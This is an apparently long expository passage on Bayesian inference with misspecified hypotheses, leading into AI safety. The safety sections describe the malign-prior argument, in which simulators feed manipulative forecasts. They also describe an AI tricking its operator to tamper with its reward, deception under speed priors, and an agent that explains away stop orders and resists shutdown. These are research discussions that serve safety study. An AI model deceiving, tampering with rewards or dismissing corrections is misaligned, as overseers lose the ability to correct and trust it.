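In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories proposed so far is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turned this into a precise rule. The agent gives the catch-all a probability τ and multiplies the priors of its existing theories by 1 − τ. When someone thinks of a new theory, the agent takes its prior out of τ and applies Bayes' rule to it using all the old evidence. The older theories keep the same odds relative to one another.

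In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for Salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive. This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in a careful kitchen and 0.00032 in a careless one, so it favours a careless kitchen by 3.2 million to one. But both probabilities are tiny, so she wonders whether the test strips are contaminated and would turn positive on any dish. If she gives that theory a prior of 1% and divides the rest equally between the other two, the five positive results raise its probability to 98%.

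This 98% assumes that one of her three theories is true. Nobody can calculate how probable five positive tests would be under the catch-all, the hypothesis that every known theory is false, so the overall probability of the evidence has an unknown term. Shimony thought the catch-all should not even have a numerical prior, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. The agent can admit that all its theories may be wrong, but it can't use Bayes' rule to work out how likely this is or when to look for new theories.

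The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the same rule about odds in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. In 2014 they extended their theory to people who expect surprises. Such a person assigns a probability to discovering something they cannot now imagine, and a utility to whatever it turns out to be.

Steele and Stefansson argue that rationality does not always require an agent to keep the old odds. The inspector's case suggests why. If the strips are contaminated, her tests are not evidence about the kitchen. If contamination is equally likely in both kinds of kitchen, the probability that the kitchen is careful rises from less than one in three million to about 49%. The old odds still hold only between "careful kitchen with good strips" and "careless kitchen with good strips", which are not quite the theories she thought she was comparing.

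*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) also raises a problem for reverse Bayesianism and argues that no plausible restriction on the rule would solve it. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) replies that the agent should revise its list of possibilities before extending its probabilities to the new ones. The inspector would begin by noticing that both her original theories assumed good strips.

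Under this rule, the agent may also never learn to forecast correctly, even after someone has proposed the true theory, as Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) proved in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already has this hypothesis, but people keep proposing false theories on which the next toss is certain to be tails. If the agent gives each new theory a probability of 20%, its forecast for tails keeps jumping from 10% to at least 28%.

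Small priors do not prevent this, because people can design a theory to fit the old data perfectly. After nine heads and a tail, a theory that "predicted" exactly that sequence needs a prior of only 1 in 200 to reach a probability of 11%. To solve this, Sterkenburg and de Heide treat each new theory as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did, so that it can gain only from future successes. They prove that this restores convergence, provided the new theories' priors come from a limited reserve. But Einstein's theory would then have gained no support from explaining Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, and the inspector's five positive tests would not support her suspicion about the strips.

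### Competing with a pool of forecasters

The universal predictor's method also works with a small pool of forecasters, and the regret bound does not require any of them to be right. The agent takes a weighted average of their forecasts. After each outcome, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

Suppose two weather forecasters start with equal weights. One puts the chance of rain at 80% and the other at 30%, so the agent forecasts 55%. If it rains, the first forecaster's weight rises to 73%. If both repeat their forecasts the next day, the agent's forecast is 66%. By the regret bound, the agent's total log loss will never exceed the better forecaster's by more than one bit, whatever the weather does. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the weights measure past success, not the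 probability that a forecaster has the true theory. Sterkenburg notes that results like this are central to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's approach to the problem of induction.

The method also works with forecasters who have only partial knowledge. In *Using and Combining Predictors That Specialize* (1997), Yoav Freund and colleagues let forecasters abstain. The agent averages only the forecasts it receives, adjusts the weights of those who made them without changing their combined total, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose a forecaster with a weight of 1/1024 makes forecasts only on days when the wind blows from the sea. Over those days, the agent's total loss exceeds that forecaster's by at most 10 bits, even if the weather on all other days follows no pattern.

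But the agent may still do badly if everyone in the pool does. And Bayes' rule can shift weight much too quickly when all the hypotheses are wrong, as it did for the agent that watched a fair coin and considered only biases of 40% and 60%. Tempered updating slows this down:

new weight ∝ old weight × (probability given to what happened)^η

Here η is a number between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 makes the agent ignore the data. With η at 0.01, a lead of 100 heads gives odds of only 1.5 to one in favour of the 60% coin, instead of 4 × 10¹⁷ to one, and the agent forecasts heads with a probability of 52%. But if the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, this agent needs 100 times as many tosses to become as confident as an agent using Bayes' rule.

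Grünwald and van Ommen suggest choosing η from the data by trying several values and picking the one for which hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior would have made the best forecasts. This scores hypotheses individually, so mixing them cannot improve the score by imitating a pattern that none of them contains. Grünwald has proved that, under certain conditions, a small enough η makes the posterior concentrate near the closest hypothesis. The method would help little with the two coins, though, because both hypotheses forecast a fair coin equally badly. Tempering also only redistributes weight among the hypotheses the agent already has.

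Competing with a pool becomes much harder when the agent's actions have lasting effects. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a theorem showing that when an adversary partly controls the environment, an agent's shortfall against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps in each attempt. The paper therefore uses a weaker standard to judge the agent.

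### Hypotheses about part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set includes every weighted average of its members. For a single coin toss, a hypothesis might be that the probability of heads lies between 30% and 45%. The agent works out each policy's lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

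In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis contains every distribution with this property, so it allows the odd-numbered bits to be anything, including the answers of a halting oracle.

Suppose the agent earns one unit for each bit it guesses correctly. Over 100 bits, it can guarantee 50 units by guessing 0 for every even bit. Guessing 0 for every odd bit might earn it nothing more, since they could all be 1s. But if it tosses a fair coin for each odd bit, it will get half of them right on average, as long as the bits do not depend on its tosses. This guarantees an expected payoff of 75 units. No policy can guarantee more, because the odd bits might be random.

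An agent usually doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it has to learn. Appel and Kosoy define its regret against a hypothesis as

T × (best guaranteed payoff per round) − (expected total payoff over T rounds)

in the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average payoff eventually at least matches the guarantee, up to an error that tends to zero. This requires only that the world satisfy one of the agent's hypotheses, which can leave most of the world undescribed.

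More than one hypothesis can be true at once. If the odd bits are all 1s, "the even bits are 0" and "the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are 1" are both true. An agent with low regret against both will eventually earn almost one unit per bit. If it has only the first hypothesis, it may keep guessing the odd bits at random forever.

### Why not take an average?

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says that an agent that averages over all the distributions in the set loses the guarantee, because any average is a single distribution and the agent is back to ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

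For example, averaging evenly over all possible odd bits gives the fair-coin measure. An agent with this belief would pay 0.45 units for a bet that returns 1 unit if the next odd bit is 0. If the seller knows the sequence and offers the bet only when the bit will be 1, the agent loses every time. It never learns to refuse, because under the fair-coin measure past bits are no evidence about later ones. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses from the start, since the worst case is a certain loss.

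Kosoy adds that if the odd bits don't match anything in a Bayesian agent's prior, the agent may also fail to learn the even bits. This can happen, but Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised universal predictor learns a fixed rule like this one. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, nobody knows whether it would also succeed if the even bits were tosses of a biased coin. A pool of forecasters can handle both cases if it includes a suitable one that abstains on the odd bits. The case for infra-Bayesianism is therefore stronger as a theory of decisions than as a forecasting method.

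It also needs a new way to update. Imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent can choose between two bets:

- Bet A pays 1 unit if the ball is red or yellow. Its guaranteed value is 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls.
- Bet B pays 1 unit if the ball is black or yellow. Its guaranteed value is 2/3.

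The agent plans to choose B, then learns that the ball is not yellow. This should not change its plan, since both bets would have paid the same for a yellow ball. But if the agent applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set, it would switch to A, because the guaranteed value of B drops to zero (there may be no black balls) while that of A stays at 1/3.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording, for each distribution, the value that the ruled-out outcomes would have contributed. With those contributions included, A is still worth 1/3 and B 2/3. Kosoy acknowledges that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule.

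### Recent bounds and the cost of caution

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved a regret bound for an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions when each action has a fixed but unknown set of possible outcome distributions. The bound grows roughly with the square root of T, the number of attempts, and with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy improved it to be proportional to the number of dimensions. For tasks with several steps, they also replaced the best earlier bound, which grew with T^(2/3), with one that grows with T^(1/2). Over a million attempts, ignoring other factors, this reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

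Appel and Kosoy's method imitates a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The prices keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit reliably forever, and the market's total error must stay small. However, the method is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm could achieve square-root regret on tasks with several steps.

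*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a related problem in which the learner may give several answers at once. The learner makes a mistake if none of its answers is correct or if the true hypothesis rules any of them out. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the best possible learner's number of mistakes over N rounds stays bounded, grows like √N, or grows like N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

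*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the guarantees proved so far as "pretty weak". Its example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns, and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, it is doing better than any of its hypotheses guarantees. Low regret requires it to earn only the guaranteed amount, so it could now touch the stove and still have low regret. One could add hypotheses that limit how bad unexplained events are on average, but someone would have to choose the averaging period. A long enough run of bad luck can refute a hypothesis that uses a fixed period. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent may have no time to test the hypothesis before acting on it.

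The first working infra-Bayesian learning agent gives an idea of what caution costs. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested it on a choice between two options. One paid a unit 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better-paying option could also lose 1,000 units. The reported losses imply that this had a 1% chance of happening on each of 100 tries. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worse case:

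| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the expected shortfall compared with someone who knows which world they are in. Caution protected the agent from a catastrophic prior, but in mostly safe worlds it nearly always chose the worse option. The comparison also depends on how bad the Bayesian agent's prior is. In another test, Aryal and colleagues had an unknown process reset the chances of reward every round, between 30% and 70% for one option and between 40% and 80% for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, as would a Bayesian with a uniform prior. They acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

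### Beliefs about what a program will do

An agent can also be uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows, such as a distant digit of π. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, because it gives every theorem a probability of one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates.

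The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day, the program proves more theorems and sets new prices. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a fast program lists other programs that all halt, though some take longer than the age of the universe. On day n, the market sets a price for "the nth program halts". A trader buys a share when this price is below 90 cents, then waits for that program to halt before buying again. It never risks more than 90 cents, and it gains at least 10 cents each time. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, its profit would be unlimited. So the price must eventually stay at 90 cents or more, even though many of the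 programs will not halt until long afterward. The same argument works for any price below a dollar.

Programs that never halt are harder, because there may be no proof that they never halt. For these programs, the probability assigned to "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero for any computable function f, however quickly it grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can set such prices. Each day, it combines a growing number of traders into one and finds prices at which this combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever statements turn out to be true. Traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader who bought at any price up to 50 cents and sold at any higher price could leave the market with no suitable price.

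A logical inductor can believe that Dai's black box is right about every program, which the universal predictor can't. The claim is a single mathematical statement if the language has a symbol for the box's answers. The axioms do not refute it, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor assigns to any statement the axioms do not refute tends to a limit above zero. Evidence can then raise that probability. Demski had hoped for a prior that would let an agent explicitly recognise a halting oracle, and a logical inductor comes close to providing one.

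Putnam's argument still applies to each day's prices, because they are computable. The argument fails for the limiting prices only because no program can compute them. A program that could compute them could also choose between every statement of arithmetic and its negation without ever contradicting the axioms, which logicians have proved impossible. So no program can calculate in general how long the prices take to settle. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use, and the theory does not specify how an agent should act.

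### Two hard cases

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age and Dai's black box are useful tests because they involve different kinds of failure. Kelvin relied on a false assumption, while the box's full behaviour is impossible to compute.

| Method | Kelvin's estimate | The black box |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all | He could give his range only on the assumption that one of his theories was true | The agent can add the oracle theory once someone suggests it, but cannot calculate all its forecasts |
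| Pool of forecasters | Little help, because there was no series of known ages on which to score anyone | The agent forecasts almost as well as the best member, but has no belief about what the box is |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A hypothesis that left the interior open would have allowed billions of years | The agent can learn to rely on the answers without predicting them |
| Logical induction | No help, because his arithmetic was sound | The agent can believe that the box is always right |

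Infra-Bayesianism seems to suit Kelvin's case best, but a wide enough hypothesis would have replaced his estimate with a range too broad to be very useful. He would also have needed a reason to leave the Earth's interior unspecified, and none of these methods would have led him to Perry's idea of slowly flowing rock.

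## Does a narrower set of hypotheses make an AI safer?

Some researchers want to leave certain hypotheses out of an AI system because a system that took them seriously might become dangerous. Others worry more about a system that can't consider that it might be wrong. Both concerns can be justified, because they are about different hypotheses.

### The malign prior argument

The universal prior ignores how long programs take to run, so a short program can simulate a whole universe for billions of years, long enough for intelligent life to evolve inside it. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that some of these simulated civilisations would try to influence anyone who used the universal prior, and that they might succeed.

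Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how this could happen:

- A civilisation discovers that its universe has simple laws. It infers that a short program generates its universe, so events there affect the forecasts of anyone who uses the universal prior.
- It works out where a short program would be likely to read data from its universe. In the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, this might be a single cell checked at regular intervals.
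- It simulates other universes, looking for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions. It then makes the chosen cell spell out what those people's sensors will record.
- The program's forecasts are correct, so it gains weight. When an important decision arrives, the civilisation changes the output to suit its own aims.

The change of behaviour doesn't lengthen the program, because the civilisation decides on it and no code has to specify it. Mark Xu estimates that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way to read out the data would take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

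An honest program could simulate our own universe and read the data from the right camera. But it has to specify that camera among all the places it could read data from, including the insides of stars. The simulators can ignore most of these places because they care only about people making important decisions with a suitable version of the prior. Mark Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would multiply the simulators' weight by a billion to a trillion, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

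That saving is too small to offset the 128 bits needed to describe the universe. But if only one readable place in 10⁴⁰ belongs to someone making a decision, the simulators save another 133 bits, and the malign program outweighs the honest one. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument shows that a danger is possible but not how large it is.

The regret bound limits the damage the simulators can do. If an honest program forecasts perfectly and has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the universal predictor can lose at most 1,000 bits in total. It loses about 10 bits each time it gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand, so the simulators could cause at most about 100 mistakes of this size. However, a single mistake could do serious harm if the question was whether a new AI system was safe to run.

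### Could the simulators succeed?

The AI researcher Michael Cohen doubts that a civilisation could deliberately control the output of the program simulating it. The program writes its output on a tape that it never reads, so nothing inside the simulated universe reveals which events affect the tape. In the discussion of *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen imagines a machine with 80 rules, each of which might also output 0, 1 or nothing. Even a civilisation that knew everything else about the machine would face 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, and have no reason to prefer any of them.

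Christiano replies that an honest program has the same difficulty. None of those 3⁸⁰ possibilities reads data from a camera. That would take many more rules, and most ways of adding them produce rubbish, though a few happen to read a particular camera. A civilisation could try to control many other possible outputs at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized clumps or causing collisions of unprecedented energy. Christiano expects programs that read such conspicuous signals to have more weight than programs that read an ordinary camera. The civilisation could also save resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would reduce the program's weight by about 7 bits.

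*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why Wyeth now takes the argument more seriously. Wyeth had thought that if the universal predictor suspects it is being simulated, we should probably suspect the same. But the predictor has no built-in expectation that it runs on a computer. It treats data from a dust cloud much like data from a robot's camera, although every real predictor is a physical object that was built or evolved. Simulators who look only for predictors could exploit this mistake.

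Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and have enough computing power to simulate many others. Its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about universes they will never visit. Since only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, important moments that are easy to specify must eventually become rare. The predictor should then learn that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years.

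The problem may not depend on the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest, superintelligent forecasting system that people consult about a possible war with aliens. The war would go well by ordinary calculation, but the system also considers Bostrom's argument that it may be in a simulation. If it thinks the aliens are running many simulations of this decision in which war ends badly, it may honestly forecast a bad outcome. Any hypothesis class rich enough to include such simulations could cause this problem.

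### Making long computations expensive

Simulating a universe takes a lot of computation, so one possible remedy is to give slow programs less weight. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, assumes that a machine with limited resources generated our data. He proposes a speed prior, under which the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t.

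Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant with a simpler formula:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Suppose one program has 1,000 bits and prints x in a million steps, while another has 990 bits and takes a trillion. The universal prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times as much weight as the longer one, whereas the speed prior gives the longer, faster program about 977 times as much weight as the shorter one.

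A preference for speed need not make forecasts much worse. If a program takes n³ steps to print n digits, the speed prior's penalty for time is 3 log n bits, or about 60 bits after a million digits. For worlds that involve chance, Filan and colleagues prove that if a program can estimate the world's probabilities in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n), the predictor's expected extra loss is at most

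2D + 2√(LD)

where L is the expected loss of someone who knows the true probabilities, and D grows at most in proportion to log n. The loss on each forecast lies between zero and one. If D were 20 after a million coin tosses, someone who knew that the coin was fair would make about 500,000 wrong guesses, and the predictor would make at most about 6,400 more.

The speed prior is also computable, although Filan and colleagues show that computing their version takes more than polynomial time. As with any computable predictor, there are lists of halting programs on which its loss grows in proportion to n. It would also be slow to accept a true theory that required enormous computation. Schmidhuber has used this bias against such theories to predict that large quantum computers will not work well, so the choice of prior can affect what an agent expects from ordinary physics.

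The speed prior would penalise the simulators' program by about 399 bits if simulating their universe took 10¹²⁰ steps. A program that directly simulated our entire universe might receive a similar penalty, so a fast, approximate model of the camera's surroundings would probably do better than either.

But a malign program doesn't have to simulate a whole universe. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that a short, fast program could reason abstractly about what simulators would do, much as people do when they discuss this argument. A reader of the essay asked how such a program would know what the simulators wanted without simulating them. The program could reasonably guess some common aims, but it might have much less control over the details.

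Some researchers hope that a preference for speed would also discourage deception. A system that pretends to share its designers' goal while pursuing another must keep track of both goals, which takes extra computation. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives this argument and a rebuttal. If a system has to handle many different tasks, training may favour a fast general learner that looks for the simplest solution to each task. This could bring back both the preference for short programs and the risk of deception.

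### An AI in a sealed room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses a limit on memory in its design for an AI that would not seek power, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining rewards in that episode are zero. BoMAI tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, so anything it causes outside the room happens too late to increase that reward.

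BoMAI must also believe that its reward is whatever the operator types. In another model of the world, the reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains later, which someone outside may have altered by then. Both models fit the data equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But an AI that believed the second model might trick the operator into leaving the room and starting something that changes the stored reward.

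To discourage such models, Cohen and colleagues let a model use unlimited memory between episodes but only a limited amount during each episode. A model that freezes the outside world until the door opens needs less memory during the episode. Each extra bit of memory used during an episode multiplies the model's prior by β, a number between 0 and 1. They prove that as β approaches zero, so does the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to models in which influencing the outside world could raise its current reward.

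The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of this dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model does. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at neural networks that performed well in ten simulated environments. The networks' widest layers ranged from 8 units in one of the simplest environments to 1,600 in one of the most complex. This suggests larger environments need more memory, but it doesn't test the effect of adding a surrounding world to the same room.

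A very small β penalises dangerous models heavily, but it also slows learning. With β at 0.01, a dangerous model that needs 10 extra bits of memory starts with its weight reduced by a factor of 10²⁰. But if the true model needs 100 bits more than a crude one, the true model's weight is reduced by a factor of 10²⁰⁰, and it needs about 664 bits of evidence to catch up. BoMAI is also guaranteed only to use safe models eventually. A model can still use unlimited memory between episodes and could apparently simulate a civilisation then, so the design does not obviously solve the malign prior problem.

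### Leaving people out of the model

In 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should pay more attention to AI systems that do not model human minds. Such a system might design materials or prove theorems with as little information as possible about the people who would use its work.

One advantage of a narrower set of hypotheses is that people could check the AI's work more reliably. Suppose engineers notice 99% of the dangerous flaws that arise by accident in bridge designs. If a system knows nothing about the engineers, they should catch about 99 of every 100 flawed designs it proposes. A system with a good model of the engineers could search for designs they would approve, and might find many with flaws they would miss. This could happen even if the system did not intend to deceive anyone, because a search for approval would find these designs as readily as good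 ones.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and that systems that model people might contain reasoners with goals their designers did not expect. A system without human models would be less able to manipulate people.

Excluding human models would make an AI much less useful, because much of what people want from it, such as good medical advice, depends on what they value and how they will respond. Human models are also hard to exclude. Text, software and even the choice of training problems contain information about the people who made them, and a capable learner could reconstruct some of it.

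### Explaining away corrections

The strongest argument against a narrow hypothesis class is that an agent using it may rule out the possibility of its own error. Suppose overseers order the agent to stop in 95% of cases where its plan is harmful and in 5% of cases where the plan is harmless. Each stop order multiplies the odds that the plan is harmful by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

If the agent assigns harm a prior probability of 1%, one stop raises it to about 16%, and three independent stops raise it to about 99%. An agent with a prior of zero treats every stop as a mistake by the overseers, no matter how many it receives.

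It may also become more suspicious of them. Suppose it gives a 1% prior to the overseers being careless, which means that they stop half of all harmless plans. Each stop then multiplies the odds that they are careless by ten:

| Independent stops | Probability of harm, with a 1% prior | Probability of harm, with a zero prior | Zero-prior agent's probability that its overseers are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
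| 0 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 78% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 0% | 91% |

The agent grows more confident that its overseers are careless because that is the best explanation among the hypotheses it considers. The same thing happened to the agent that watched a fair coin but considered only biased ones. An agent with the same doubts about its overseers but a 1% prior probability of harm would still reach an 86% probability of harm after being stopped three times, assuming that careless overseers also stop 95% of harmful plans.

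This difference affects when the agent abandons a plan. Suppose a harmless plan gains one unit and a harmful one loses ten. The agent should abandon the plan once the probability of harm exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An agent with a 1% prior would therefore stop after the first order. With a prior of 0.1%, it would stop after the second, and with a prior of zero, it would never have a reason to stop.

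In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent can have an incentive to let a person switch it off if it is uncertain about what the person wants and expects the person's decision to be informative. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied what happens when such an agent has the wrong model of the person, using simulations in which a robot took orders from someone who sometimes made mistakes. With a good model, the robot could serve the person better by inferring their preferences than by following every order. But it did much worse when its model left out something the person cared about, while including irrelevant features did less harm. They concluded that a robot should err on the side of obedience, and suggested that if it disobeys more often than expected at the start, this can be treated as a sign that its model is missing something.

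Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that an agent can lose its incentive to shut down if its set of possible goals is wrong. If every goal it considers makes continuing the best choice, a shutdown order can't change its decision. Carey therefore wanted shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small part of the system, verified by engineers, works correctly. This would be safer than relying on the agent's entire prior, but Carey found problems with simple ways of doing it.

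In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues studied a way to detect this problem in a robot arm that people could correct by pushing it. If none of the robot's hypotheses explained a push well, it learned less from that push. This kept it from drawing the wrong lesson, but it still could not learn what the person wanted. In 2021, Bobu and colleagues let people teach the robot a new feature in such cases, by guiding its arm from positions where the feature was strong to ones where it was weak. The robot could then learn from the correction.

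### Guarantees that assume the truth is included

Many safety guarantees for learning agents hold only if the world is realizable, meaning that it is in the agent's hypothesis class. Cohen and colleagues assume this for BoMAI, and say the class must then be so large that the agent can't be run in practice.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail that blocks an AI's action if a plausible theory predicts that the action will cause harm. The method relies on the fact that evidence rarely lowers the probability of a true theory by a large factor. If a theory is true, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, for any δ between 0 and 1.

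For example, suppose the true theory has a prior of 1/1,000 and δ is 1%. Then there is at least a 99% chance that its probability will always stay above 1/100,000. The guardrail can block every action that is too risky under any theory with at least that probability. With 99% confidence, it will then never allow an action that is too risky under the true theory, even though nobody knows which theory is true. Like other forms of worst-case reasoning, this may also block many harmless actions.

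If the true theory has a prior of zero, this calculation gives a lower limit of zero, so it guarantees nothing. The guardrail might allow a disastrous action because every theory in its set predicts that the action is safe. Kelvin's hypotheses about the age of the Earth agreed with one another in much the same way.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an estimate of its uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own in the world, and could serve as a guardrail for other AIs. They expected its answers to approach the correct Bayesian ones as it received more computing power. But the correct Bayesian answer depends on the hypothesis class, so more computing power does not help if the system cannot express any theory close enough to the truth.

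A wider class of hypotheses makes such guarantees more likely to apply but also weaker. If the prior is spread over a thousand times as many theories, the true one may start with a thousandth of the probability. The guardrail would then have to take into account theories a thousand times less probable, so unlikely warnings or malign programs can more easily cause it to block useful actions.

### Goals in a model that turns out to be wrong

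An agent that can change its model of the world may lose track of its goals. In 2011, de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Designers often state a goal in terms of the objects in the agent's model. If the agent switches to a better model that lacks those objects, the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

In 1800, scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose engineers had built an agent then to keep the amount of caloric in a greenhouse constant. The agent later learns that heat is the motion of molecules and that caloric doesn't exist. It could instead try to keep either the temperature or the total heat energy constant. These goals usually agree, but melting ice absorbs energy without getting warmer, so the agent would have to choose between them.

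De Blanc suggested comparing how the agent's old and new models behave. For simple models with finitely many states, the agent matches states in the new model with states in the old one so that the same actions have results as similar as possible. It then gives each new state the value of the old states it matches. This gives the agent a definite answer, but two models can behave alike and still differ in something people care about.

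A fixed, narrow class of hypotheses would prevent the crisis because the agent would never replace its model. But if the model is wrong, the agent might indefinitely protect something that doesn't exist. AIXI avoids both problems because its goal is defined by the rewards it observes. However, Cohen and colleagues argue that this would lead it to take control of the source of those rewards if it could.

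### An agent that cannot question its prior

Dai's essay *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* makes the broader argument that an agent built to maximise expected utility with the universal prior could not see that its prior was wrong or that Bayes' rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. People, by contrast, began with no concept of probability, learned to analyse gambles, and eventually developed Bayesian reasoning and the universal prior. Some of them then found reasons to think that these ideas were also wrong or incomplete.

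One of the agent's programs might contain every argument in this debate, but the agent would use it only to predict what philosophers will write, not to change how it reasons.

Dai was unsure why people can do better. Philosophical ability might be common among possible minds, a side effect of something else that evolution favoured, or luck. If it is rare, designers can't expect an intelligent system to have it automatically. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether an AI that approximates universal induction might do as well as any other agent we could build, even without correct beliefs. The regret bound is encouraging about forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that a very powerful AI would correct a mistake in its own principles.

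This worry applies most clearly to an agent with an explicit, permanent prior. Today's language models have no explicit list of hypotheses. They can discuss objections to the universal prior because they learned from people who raised those objections, but that does not mean a good objection would change how they reason. If people can still retrain a system, they can correct a mistake that the system cannot detect, so it matters a great deal that the system does not explain away their corrections.

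### Which restrictions are worth having?

Restricting an agent to computable worlds does little to make it safer. The malign programs are computable, so the restriction doesn't exclude them. A richer prior would include them too, along with civilisations that have halting oracles. Excluding uncomputable worlds might keep an agent from pursuing some strange schemes, but it also keeps the agent from believing an overseer who correctly tells it that a device is an oracle.

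A limit on size would exclude most universes that contain simulators, but it would not exclude a small program that reasons about simulators without running them. The limit also seems to be a worse defence against Pascal's mugging than bounded utility.

Restricting a system's hypotheses to certain subjects seems most useful when its task is narrow and technical. A program that designs bridges has little need for a model of its reviewers, and the reviewers are safer if it doesn't have one. But an agent without any model of people can't treat their orders as evidence that it has made a mistake. Its designers would need a shutdown mechanism that works whether or not the agent sees a reason to stop, which is close to what Carey recommended. An agent meant to learn from its overseers should be able to believe that it is wrong when they correct it.

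Every real system has limited running time, so its designers can only choose how to apply the limit. A speed prior gives slow hypotheses a low probability that evidence can raise, whereas a strict cut-off gives them zero probability. In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one reader favours a cut-off because the regret bound still holds for every program within the limits. Another replies that the limit would usually exclude our own universe, which takes far too much computation to simulate. The agent would then have to rely on whatever fast programs happened to predict well, and one of these might be a reasoner with its own goals. Much like the simulators that the cut-off was supposed to exclude, it could forecast accurately for years and then make a false forecast when doing so would help it.
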